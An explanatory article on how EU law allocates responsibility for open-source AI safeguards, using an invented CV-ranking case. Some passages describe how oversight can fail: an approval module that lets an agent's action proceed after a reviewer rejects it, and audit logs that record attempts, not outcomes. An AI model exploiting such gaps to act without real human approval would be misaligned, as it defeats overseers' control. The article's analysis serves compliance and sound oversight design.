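# Who is responsible for AI safeguards taken from open-source software

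## What is an open-source safeguard, and who stands between its author and the people affected?

An open-source safeguard is software, or an AI model, that anyone may use, change and share under a free licence, and that its authors present as a way to make AI systems safer, fairer or easier to bring into line with the law. Some safeguards block harmful text. Others hold an action until a person approves it, record what a system did, or compare how it treats men and women. Companies build them into the AI products they sell because, as with open-source databases, the licence costs nothing and someone else has already done the work.

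The arrangement makes it hard to tell who is responsible when a safeguard fails. The author usually doesn't know who uses the code. The company that built it into a product may never have read it, and the customer who runs the product may not know it is there. A job applicant rejected by the product almost certainly doesn't know. Three European Union laws are relevant: the AI Act, which regulates AI systems; the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices; and the new Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for defective products. Each has its own rules for open-source software.

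The AI Act also uses the narrower term "safety component" for a part of a product or AI system that protects the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A bias test would not normally count as one.

### The kinds of safeguard

Guard models classify the inputs or outputs of another AI system as acceptable or not. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the guard takes a user's prompt, and optionally the system's reply, and returns a verdict against a list of hazards. The French company Mistral released a more adaptable guard, Shieldstral, on 4 August 2026. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that the user of the model supplies some context, a single yes-or-no question (such as whether a text promotes violence) and the content to judge. The model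 produces raw scores for "yes" and "no", and a standard formula turns them into a number between 0 and 1: e^yes / (e^yes + e^no). Raw scores of 2 and 0, for example, give about 0.88. The model does not block content itself, so somebody still has to decide whether 0.88 is high enough to count as unsafe and write the code that acts on the answer.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works similarly, but it takes a whole written policy and returns its reasoning along with a conclusion. Developers decide "how, if at all" to use those conclusions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). OpenAI also admits there that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that running the model on all of a platform's content can be slow and expensive.

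Rule-based filters apply instructions that a developer has written in advance. NeMo Guardrails, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, sits between an application and its language model. The developer attaches checks, or "rails", to the user's input, the documents the system retrieves, the course of the dialogue, the tools the system calls and the final output. A rail can reject a message or alter it, for instance by masking an e-mail address. Some rails call a guard model, so the categories of filter and guard model overlap. NVIDIA writes in its *Overview of the NeMo Guardrails Library* that guardrails make an application "safer and more secure". But it warns in the project's README that the built-in ones "may or may not be suitable for a given production use case", and that a configuration without any rails essentially forwards requests to the model.

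Human-approval steps are part of agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building AI agents. These agents are systems that carry out tasks by calling other programs, or "tools". LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a module in this widely used framework that "lets you add human oversight to agent tool calls". The developer lists the tools that need approval. When the agent proposes to use one of them, the module halts the run, saves its state and waits. A reviewer can then approve the call, edit it, reject it with a reason, or answer in the tool's place. Tools not on the list run without a pause. The developer can also require approval for only some uses of a listed tool, such as database queries that change data.

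Audit loggers record what an agent did. *Maatora* is a "tamper-evident audit log" whose makers advertise it as built for Article 12 of the AI Act, which covers record-keeping. Such logs typically store, with each entry, a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one. This makes later changes detectable but doesn't ensure that the record is informative. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also keeps an audit trail, and Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the trail records attempts, not outcomes. If an agent fetches stale data from a website, the log will still show an action that was allowed and carried out.

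Bias-testing toolkits compare a system's results across groups of people. Fairlearn, a Python library that began at Microsoft and is now a community project, can calculate the share of women and the share of men a hiring model would shortlist. If the model shortlists 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.20, with a difference of 0.10 and a ratio of about 0.67. The developer must choose the groups and the measure, and decide whether the result is acceptable. The developer also needs data on the applicants' sex or ethnicity to compare those groups.

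Compliance scanners check AI systems against the EU AI Act. With the *EU AI Act Compliance Kit*, a team writes a structured description of its system. The tool then assigns a risk tier, checks the evidence the team has entered and produces what the project calls "audit-ready reports", which can be no better than the description. Another scanner, AIR Blackbox, searches Python files for patterns that its author has matched to six articles of the Act. For example, using a logging library counts towards record-keeping, and approval workflows or even rate limits count towards human oversight. In *I Scanned 5 Popular Open-Source AI Projects for EU AI Act Compliance*, Shotwell reports that AIR Blackbox scored 91% when run on its own code, while four popular projects scored between 2.5% and 48%. Its own high score is unsurprising, because the same person wrote the code and chose the patterns. Shotwell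 acknowledges that the tool "tells you what's missing, not whether you're legally compliant."

### What the authors claim, and what the licence leaves out

The same project can make stronger claims on one page than on another. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), the launch announcement, lists "compliance grading", a mapping to the AI Act and approval workflows among the features. In the documentation, Microsoft's *Compliance* describes the mappings as "internal self-assessments, not third-party certifications", and the list of limitations adds that the toolkit is not a "turnkey compliance solution". The *EU AI Act Compliance Kit* likewise leaves final decisions on conformity to qualified lawyers. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* says of halo-record, another open-source audit trail, "Nobody gets certified by any of this." These caveats are commendable, but a buyer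 who sees only "human oversight" or "audit-ready" in a product brochure will not see them.

The projects' licences disclaim more than any of the caveats do. Most of the projects above use either the MIT licence or the Apache License 2.0. The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software, provided they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. It offers the software "as is" and "without warranty of any kind", including any warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose. The Apache licence also grants permission to use the contributors' patents. It too offers the work "as is", and it makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using it. Both licences exclude the authors' liability for damage, though the Apache licence makes an exception for whatever the applicable law requires. How far these exclusions hold up in court, especially against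 an injured person who never agreed to them, depends on liability law rather than the licence.

A company that buys software normally gets a contract in which the supplier promises to deliver something that matches a description. If the software does not match, the customer can demand a repair, a refund or damages. A company that downloads a free package gets little more than permission to use it. Nobody has agreed to a specification or promised to fix the next bug or keep the project going for another year. Lawyers in different countries disagree about whether the licence counts as a contract, but even where it does, it contains no promise that the safeguard works. A company that wants such a promise can usually buy it separately from a firm that sells support. The Apache licence allows people who pass the software on to charge for a warranty, so long as they give it on their own responsibility.

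A project's licence also matters, because the AI Act reserves its open-source exemptions for software that people may freely access, use, modify and redistribute. Being free to download is not enough. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, points out that components which their suppliers sell or otherwise monetise should not benefit. Licences differ even between similar safeguards. IBM's guard model, Granite Guardian, has the Apache licence, whereas Meta distributes Llama Guard 3 under what *NeuronGuard* (2026) calls a "custom commercial license". Sometimes the free version lacks the safeguard altogether. Label Studio, a tool for labelling AI training data, has an open-source edition, but a feature table in the company's *Operationalizing Compliance with the EU AI Act’s High-Risk Requirements* shows audit logs and the assignment of reviewers only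 in the paid one.

### From maintainer to affected person

At least two organisations usually stand between the author of a safeguard and the people it should protect. The maintainer controls the project's development and releases, and may be a large company, a foundation or one person working in their spare time. The integrator builds the package into a product. If that product is an AI system, the integrator will usually be its "provider" under the AI Act, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even free of charge. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, for example a bank or an employer. The people affected by the system have no say in how the safeguard is developed, integrated or used.

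Real chains involve more parties. The integrator may get its language model from yet another company, and AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* notes that the Act keeps that model legally distinct from the product built on it. The safeguard will also depend on other open-source packages, each with its own maintainer.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that nobody in such a chain fully understands how the whole system works. (Their "deployer" is roughly the integrator here, and their "user" is what the Act calls the deployer.) Developers know the weaknesses of what they made but not how others will use it, while users know how they will use it but not its weaknesses. Reed and colleagues say a risk can stay hidden from the organisation at the end of the chain because a supplier keeps what it knows to itself, typically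 for commercial reasons, or doesn't know that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from the way two suppliers' technologies interact, and so appear only in use.

Commercial secrecy should be less of a problem with open source, since anyone can read the code and, often, a candid list of its limits. The interaction problem remains, as in LangChain's approval module. An integrator can write a small function that selects which actions need a reviewer, and the module runs it once before pausing for review and again when the agent resumes. If the function returns a different result the second time, the action can go ahead even though the reviewer rejected it. LangChain documents this behaviour, so the maintainer has hidden nothing, and the integrator's function may look sensible on its own. The reviewer, who works for the deployer, has no reason to suspect that clicking "reject" did nothing.

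### Four responsibilities that go by the name of oversight

People use "oversight" to mean at least four jobs, and different members of the chain may do them.

One task is to build the means of oversight into a system, such as a pause before it acts, a stop button, and a screen that lets a person understand what it proposes. Most of this design work happens before anyone uses the product, and an open-source module can supply much of the code.

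Oversight requires a person with enough time, training and authority to look at actual cases and sometimes say no. *Article 14 at runtime*, a contributor's post on the European Commission's discussion platform, Futurium, argues that oversight must be "effective, not merely present". Its counterexamples are a log file that nobody reads and a review queue that flags every event. The post is not an official Commission position, but its point seems hard to dispute. A recruiter who approves 500 rejections an hour has the means of oversight but is not exercising it. LangChain offers to "add human oversight", but a developer can add only the opportunity for it.

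Another job is to know and document which packages the system contains, along with their versions, settings and known limits. The other jobs depend on this. For example, nobody can repair a faulty approval module without knowing that it is in the product.

Compensating for harm is also a separate responsibility. It arises after the harm has happened, and it can fall on a company that was not careless, because product liability in the EU does not depend on fault. One company could build the means of oversight, a second could neglect to use them, and a third could have to pay the compensation.

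### An invented example: CV-ranking software

The following case is invented. A software company, the vendor, sells an employer a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The program carries the vendor's brand, and the employer installs it on its own servers and uses it to decide whom to interview. Both companies are in the EU, and the vendor first puts the program on the market in January 2028.

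The vendor developed the ranking model itself and took three other parts from public repositories:

- an approval module, which should hold every rejection until a recruiter confirms it, and which two volunteers maintain in their spare time;
- a logger, which records each ranking and each recruiter's decision, and whose maintainer is a company that also sells a paid edition;
- a bias-testing library, which compares shortlisting rates between groups, and whose development a non-profit foundation supports.

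All three are released under the MIT or Apache licence. The vendor paid nothing for them, chose the settings itself, and has no support agreement or other contact with the maintainers. Its brochure advertises human oversight, a full audit trail and bias testing, without mentioning where the software for them came from. The program ranks one applicant near the bottom, and she receives a rejection.

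January 2028 matters because the EU laws involved start to apply at different times. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software. MintMCP, a vendor of governance software for agents, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Two pieces of publicity for the safeguards, Microsoft's launch announcement and Shotwell's article, still give the old date of August 2026.

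| EU law | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Duties of providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in listed uses, such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of software and connected devices | 11 September 2026 for reporting duties; 11 December 2027 for most of the rest |
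| National laws under the new Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | 9 December 2026, for products that reach the market after that date |

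## Who must provide human oversight and other protections under the AI Act?

In the CV-ranking example, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk AI system under the AI Act and must build and document the protections. The employer is the system's deployer and must assign capable people to use them. These duties apply to the vendor and employer only if the program is high-risk, so the vendor must first establish whether it is. The maintainers of the approval module, the logger and the bias-testing library are neither providers nor deployers so long as they only publish components, even though their code may provide much of the protection.

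### Why an approval step does not take the program out of the high-risk category

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of high-risk AI. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the software is high-risk even if a recruiter confirms every rejection, because the category depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so a vendor cannot avoid the category by adding it.

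Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system that does only minor work, such as a "narrow procedural task" or preparation for somebody else's assessment. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for would qualify, but according to the draft, ranking them would not, because it involves a value judgement that is likely to influence the decision. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work. A program that infers from a CV how well an applicant would do the job is close to a standard example.

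The European Commission's draft counts several AI systems as one if they jointly have a material influence on a decision about a person. So if the vendor split the program into one module that extracts data from CVs, another that scores them and a third that sorts the scores, an exemption for one module would fall away. A component stays outside the system only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into the decision. The bias-testing library might qualify if the vendor runs it only in its own lab. The approval module clearly wouldn't, since every rejection passes through it. It probably isn't an AI system in its own right, because it follows fixed rules and infers nothing, but it is still part of the vendor's AI system.

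The Commission published these draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably use it as their starting point.

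### What the provider has to deliver

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act with the July changes marked. The table below lists the main duties, with an example of what each would involve for the vendor.

| Article | What the provider must do | In the CV-ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system before release against predefined measures and thresholds | Test whether a rejection can go out without a recruiter's approval |
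| 10, data | Examine training, validation and test data for bias, and take steps to correct it | Choose the groups and data for the bias-testing library |
| 11, technical documentation | Write a file before release that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date | Explain how the approval module and logger work in this program |
| 12, record-keeping | Build in automatic logging of relevant events | Decide which events go to the logger |
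| 13, instructions for use | Tell the deployer about the system's limits, accuracy, oversight measures, maintenance and logs | Tell the employer what recruiters must check and how updates will arrive |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Give recruiters the information and controls they need |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and keep to it for the system's whole life | Repair or replace a package that develops a fault |
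| 17, quality management | Run a quality management system that allocates responsibilities to management and staff | Put someone in charge of the borrowed packages |

A borrowed safeguard can help meet any of these requirements, but it can't meet one by itself. For example, Article 12 requires logs that help people spot risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. A tamper-evident logger can preserve whatever it receives, but if the vendor sends it only the final rankings, the record won't show that a recruiter approved 200 rejections in a minute. The vendor is responsible for that gap because it chooses which events to log.

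The maintainer's own documentation can raise the standard for the provider. LangChain warns that some set-ups let an action go ahead after a reviewer has rejected it, so a vendor using that module would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and it allows some risk to remain if the provider judges it acceptable. A provider would find it hard to use these limits to excuse a documented fault with a simple workaround.

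Testing for bias between ethnic groups requires data that EU privacy law specially protects. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases. The Digital Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, so the employer could also test the program on its own applicants. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old conditions still apply. Among other things, the testing must be strictly necessary, other data (including synthetic or anonymised data) must be inadequate, and the tester must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The ratio of 0.67 between women's and men's selection rates in the earlier example would be a reason to investigate, but neither Article 10 nor the rest of the Act sets a figure at which the provider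 has to stop.

Smaller companies can use a simplified form for the technical documentation. The Omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version of quality management, which was previously limited to the very smallest firms. They must still meet the same requirements for the product itself, such as logging and oversight.

Before selling the program, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the requirements. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the list in Article 16, under which the provider must also sign an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the system. For hiring software, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. Each step applies to the complete system. An approval module might work well in one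 product and fail in another where the developer has chosen the wrong settings, so assessing the module alone could not show whether either product complies. If the maker of a library advertises it as "built for Article 12", this can mean at most that a provider could use it to help meet Article 12.

### Who builds oversight in, and who carries it out

Article 14(3) allows two types of oversight measure, and a provider may use either or both. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as the hold on every rejection, or identify one before sale for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that the recruiter must read the full CV before confirming a rejection. A vendor that builds in nothing and only writes "the customer is responsible for human oversight" in its contract would not seem to satisfy Article 14, because it has not identified any measure for the customer to take.

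The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it misbehaves;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
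- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

An approval module with "approve", "edit" and "reject" buttons lets reviewers override the system and perhaps interrupt it. The vendor has to supply the rest of what oversight requires. A general-purpose module contains nothing about CVs, so the vendor has to explain why an applicant came 180th out of 200 and warn recruiters that the ranking is unreliable for, say, people returning from a career break. Even with good information, reviewers may miss many mistakes, though how many is an empirical question.

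The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must monitor the program as it runs. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using such a system at work, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. The applicant in the example should therefore learn that an AI system was involved, but not that two volunteers wrote its approval module.

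The employer must keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. It controls them here because it runs the program on its own servers. If the vendor hosted the program instead, under Article 16 the vendor would be largely responsible for keeping the logs.

If the employer has reason to think that the program presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use of the program. It must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. Serious incidents include death and serious injury, but also breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which presumably include the ban on sex discrimination in hiring. A recruiter who notices that the program hardly ever shortlists women may therefore have found a serious incident, which the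 employer should not handle as an ordinary support request.

Many deployers seem not to understand this. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps companies prepare for the Act reports that they often dismiss such duties as "the vendor's job". The vendor and the deployer have separate duties, and one can fail while the other complies. If the module sends out a rejection that the recruiter had stopped, the vendor has a problem under Article 14, however careful the recruiter was. If the module works but the employer's recruiters approve 500 rejections an hour, the main failure is the employer's. The vendor may still be partly at fault, because Article 14 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and bulk approval by busy recruiters is easy to foresee.

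### How a customer can become the provider

The roles are not fixed. The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes over the provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency that resold the CV-ranking program under its own brand would become the provider, although the agency and the vendor can agree on a different allocation of the duties by contract.
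- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that took a general office assistant and set it up to rank applicants would be an example.

Article 25(3) adds a rule for high-risk AI systems that are safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. The product's manufacturer counts as the system's provider if the system reaches the market with the product under the manufacturer's name, or goes into service under that name later, for instance through a software update.

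What happens to the original provider? It is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help whoever has taken over. The Digital Omnibus made this duty in Article 25(2) more concrete. Where relevant, the original provider must hand over technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance, inform the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it targeted access for testing and validation. The duty to disclose known limitations could be valuable to an employer that has inherited responsibility for a ranking model it didn't train. But it applies only to whoever first put the AI system on the market or into service. The maintainer of a logger or an approval module has done neither, so Article 25(2) does not require it to disclose anything. (Article 25(4), on agreements with suppliers of components, has its own exception for open source.)

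The original provider also owes no help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of service would therefore leave the employer that repurposed the office assistant with all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the documentation it needs to fulfil them.

The draft guidelines limit how much a seller can rely on such a line. If a company presents its system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, making the system high-risk from the start. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's examples or advertising promote them. A seller whose website shows the assistant sorting CVs could not use its terms to pass the provider's duties to a customer who followed the example.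 This seems sensible, though it leaves room for argument about systems whose makers say little about hiring.

#### An employer adds an approval layer to a system it has bought

Suppose the vendor's program had no approval module, and the employer added an open-source one so that a recruiter must approve rejections. Whether the employer becomes the provider depends on whether this addition is a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change after the sale that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose.

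If the vendor instructed customers to hold rejections for review, the employer has made a change the vendor planned, so it remains a deployer. If the vendor didn't foresee the change, the employer's role depends on what the added layer does. A layer that only holds finished results before they reach the e-mail server leaves the ranking program unchanged and arguably doesn't modify the AI system. But a layer does affect compliance if it replaces the vendor's review screen and loses the explanation of each score, or if it stops some events from reaching the log. The employer would then be the provider of the whole program, including the ranking model.

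Under the definition, a change need only "affect" compliance, even if it improves it. Read literally, the definition could make an employer the provider for improving the oversight of a weak product. An authority seems unlikely to insist on that, but a cautious employer would ask the vendor to approve the addition in writing and include it in the instructions. The Commission has said it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should cover cases like this. They do not appear to have been published by early December 2026 either.

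#### An employer builds a system for its own use

If the employer's data team builds the ranking program from the same three packages and never sells it, the employer is both provider and deployer. A company becomes a provider by putting its system into service under its own name, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Hiring a contractor to write the code wouldn't change the employer's roles.

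The employer should expect to prepare the technical file, carry out the conformity assessment and affix a CE marking, even if the program never leaves the company. It should also expect to train its recruiters and keep the logs. It might object that an internal program with no brand isn't "under its own name", but it would be unwise to rely on this reading, which would leave the words about own use with almost no effect. These duties may be the most expensive part of using open-source tools to avoid buying hiring software.

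Both cases are fairly simple. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. An employer might buy the ranking model as an online service, run an open-source agent around it and pay a consultant to adjust both every month. The employer would then have to work out who the provider is again after each adjustment.

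### Could a guard model be a safety component?

Some AI systems are high-risk because they serve as safety components of other products or of critical infrastructure. A guard model usually isn't such a component, even though it sounds like one.

A component can qualify through its safety function or through the consequences of its failure. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the safety-function route, which now covers only components whose provider intends them to protect people or property from danger. The provider's own description of the purpose determines whether a component qualifies this way, and the recitals exclude systems that serve only to assist users, add convenience, automate tasks or improve performance. The lawmakers explained that the old wording could classify more systems as high-risk than was justified. They did not change the route based on the consequences of failure.

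A guard model that stops a shop's chatbot from insulting customers fails both tests. The European Commission does not count reputational harm, purely financial loss or inconvenience as endangering health and safety in its draft guidelines. The CV-ranking program probably contains no safety component either, because wrongly rejecting an applicant does not put them in physical danger. The program is high-risk because it is used in hiring.

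The answer changes if the guard model controls something that can injure people. In a hospital infusion pump, for example, a language model might propose dose changes and a guard model might block those that look dangerous. The manufacturer has included the guard model to prevent injury, so it fulfils a safety function. If the pump also requires a conformity assessment by an outside body, the guard model would be a high-risk AI system and the pump's manufacturer would be its provider. A developer who had published the model as a general text classifier would not have chosen this purpose. The European Commission also notes that a model becomes an AI system only with further components, such as a user interface, so a downloadable file of model weights is not yet an AI system.

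A talking toy is harder to classify. A guard model might be meant to stop the toy from encouraging a child to hurt herself. The draft guidelines count serious psychological trauma as harm to health, so this could well be a safety function. If a failure endangered the child, it wouldn't matter that the manufacturer described the filter as keeping conversations "age-appropriate", because the second route doesn't depend on that description. The draft quotes the old definition of a safety component, which the final guidelines will need to update, though its explanation of a safety function is already close to the new definition.

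### Which failures can lead to a fine

Article 99 sets fines for breaching most of these duties. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* gives the maximum for the middle tier as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower of the two applies, so a vendor with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists providers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives as the parties liable to these fines. A vendor's guide, Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, adds the bodies that carry out outside assessments, and also includes breaches of the Act's transparency rules in this tier. It describes a lower tier for giving the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which might apply to a provider that submitted a compliance scanner's report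 without checking it.

Component suppliers are not on the list. A member state also cannot easily penalise them under its general power to set penalties, because that power covers infringements "by operators", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties* shows. The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A supplier could still be liable in another capacity, for example if it also sold a complete high-risk system, and providers of general-purpose AI models face fines under a separate article. It is less clear what happens to an original provider that refuses to disclose known failure modes under Article 25(2). Neither Steptoe nor Sorena lists that duty separately, and the company is by then no longer the system's provider.

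In the CV-ranking example, suppose a recruiter stopped the applicant's rejection but the approval module let it through anyway. She can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces. The authority could fine the vendor for selling a program whose oversight didn't work. It could also fine the employer if the recruiters had no training, or if nobody had kept the logs that would show what happened. Under Article 99, it could not fine the two volunteers who wrote the module, even if the fault was in their code. The applicant would not receive any money from the fines.

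## What does the AI Act excuse open-source developers from?

In the CV-ranking example, the two volunteers who maintain the approval module have no duties to the vendor under the AI Act. They need not document the module, warn the vendor about faults or answer its e-mails. Of the Act's four exemptions for open source, only the one in Article 25(4) is much use to people like them, because the others concern complete AI systems and large models. None of the exemptions reduces the duties of the vendor or the employer, so the vendor has to find out for itself whatever the maintainers do not tell it.

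| Exemption | Who benefits | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12) | Developers of open-source AI systems | The whole Act | The rules on high-risk systems, prohibited practices and transparency |
| Article 25(4) | Suppliers of open-source tools, services, processes and components, except general-purpose AI models | The written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system | Encouragement to document their work |
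| Article 53(2) | Providers of open-source general-purpose AI models without systemic risk | Technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| Article 54(6) | The same providers, if they are based outside the EU | Appointing a representative in the EU | The same two duties |

### Complete AI systems

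Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence from the Act, but its exceptions cover almost everything the Act regulates. The exemption does not apply to systems placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, to practices that Article 5 prohibits, or to systems under Article 50, which requires providers to tell users that a chatbot is a machine and to mark the output of image generators as artificial. If the vendor published its whole CV-ranking program under the Apache licence, it would still need risk management, logs, human oversight and CE marking.

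The exemption makes little difference to the remaining systems, such as spam filters. Osborne argues that it is irrelevant to them because their developers have no obligations anyway, but providers and deployers of every AI system must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Article 2(12) presumably lifts that duty for an open-source spam filter. The duty is light, because nobody has to guarantee that any particular employee reaches a particular level of understanding.

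The exception for high-risk systems depends partly on what "placing on the market" means. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the Act's definition, which covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. A student who publishes a CV-ranking program as coursework arguably doesn't place it on the market, while a consultancy that publishes one to attract clients probably does. An employer that installed the student's program and used it for hiring would be putting it into service and would itself have a provider's duties.

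Article 50 can apply to developers who don't think of their software as a chatbot. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted final guidelines on it on 20 July 2026. Under the guidelines, an AI agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, and must do so by default wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with people. A company that releases an open-source agent for arranging job interviews therefore has to build in this disclosure.

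### Which licences qualify, and how money or data can end an exemption

The Commission's 2025 guidelines give the most detailed account of what counts as "free and open-source". They are formally about general-purpose models, and the Commission will base its enforcement on them, but they bind nobody else. There seems to be no equally detailed guidance for tools or complete systems, although recital 103 of the Act, which Osborne quotes, applies the rule against charging to all "AI components".

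A licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. If one of these rights is missing, the developer loses the exemption. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- permission for non-commercial or research use only;
- a ban on passing on the model or parts of it;
- an extra licence for companies with more than a certain number of users;
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

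A licence may require users to credit the author or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. The limits of such restrictions are uncertain. A clause against designing weapons would presumably be allowed, but one against all hiring software might not be, even though hiring decisions can affect fundamental rights.

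The MIT and Apache licences easily meet the test. Meta's custom licence for the guard model Llama Guard 3 would need checking against the list. A vendor that uses such a model may be better off if the licence fails the test, because the developer could then owe the vendor information that an open-source developer would not.

Charging for a model also ends the exemption. The Commission counts a developer as charging if the model is free for academics but not for businesses, if it works only with paid support, or if it is available only on the developer's own website and the site charges for access or shows paid advertisements. Developers can sell optional support or a premium edition and keep the exemption, as long as the free version remains usable without them. The logger in the example, whose maintainer also sells a paid edition, should therefore qualify. It would probably lose the exemption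 if the maintainer made the free edition stop working without a paid key. The Commission disregards payments between microenterprises, the EU's smallest category of company.

A developer loses the exemption if it demands personal data, just as it does if it demands money, unless it uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. It may therefore check people's identities before letting them download a model, but it loses the exemption if it adds their addresses to a marketing list.

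### The agreement that other suppliers must make

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any third party that supplies part of it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This duty starts with the other high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for hiring software. It doesn't apply to third parties that publish a tool, service, process or component under a free and open-source licence, unless it is a general-purpose AI model. This exemption covers the developers of the approval module, the logger and the bias-testing library.

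The Act does not list what the agreement should contain, but Daniel Schnurr, an information systems professor, made some suggestions in his June 2026 paper for CERRE. If the vendor had bought its logger, it might ask what the supplier designed the logger for, what risks the supplier had found, how it had tested the product and what could make the product perform worse. After the sale, the supplier might have to pass on security fixes and report serious incidents involving the same logger in other customers' systems. Schnurr did not draw up such a list for human oversight under Article 14, so it is less clear what the seller of an approval module would have to explain.

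#### Direct or step by step

Much of Schnurr's paper is about how information should pass along a chain of suppliers. Suppose the vendor builds its program on one company's AI assistant, which is itself built on another company's language model. The vendor could make a direct, or "bilateral", agreement with each company. This fits the wording of Article 25(4), which mentions only agreements with the provider of the high-risk system. But the vendor and the model's maker may not know about each other. Agents make such agreements even harder, because they can call an outside web service that neither company anticipated when it signed.

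Schnurr therefore prefers a "sequential" arrangement, in which the vendor makes an agreement only with the company it deals with, and that company gets what it needs from its own suppliers. He finds some support in recital 88, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", but concedes that Article 25(4) largely does not address what suppliers further up the chain owe one another.

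An open-source component would interrupt such a chain. If the assistant's maker took an approval module from a public repository, it would still owe the vendor information about the assistant, including how its approvals work. But it couldn't require the module's maintainers to tell it anything, so it would have to read the code and run its own tests.

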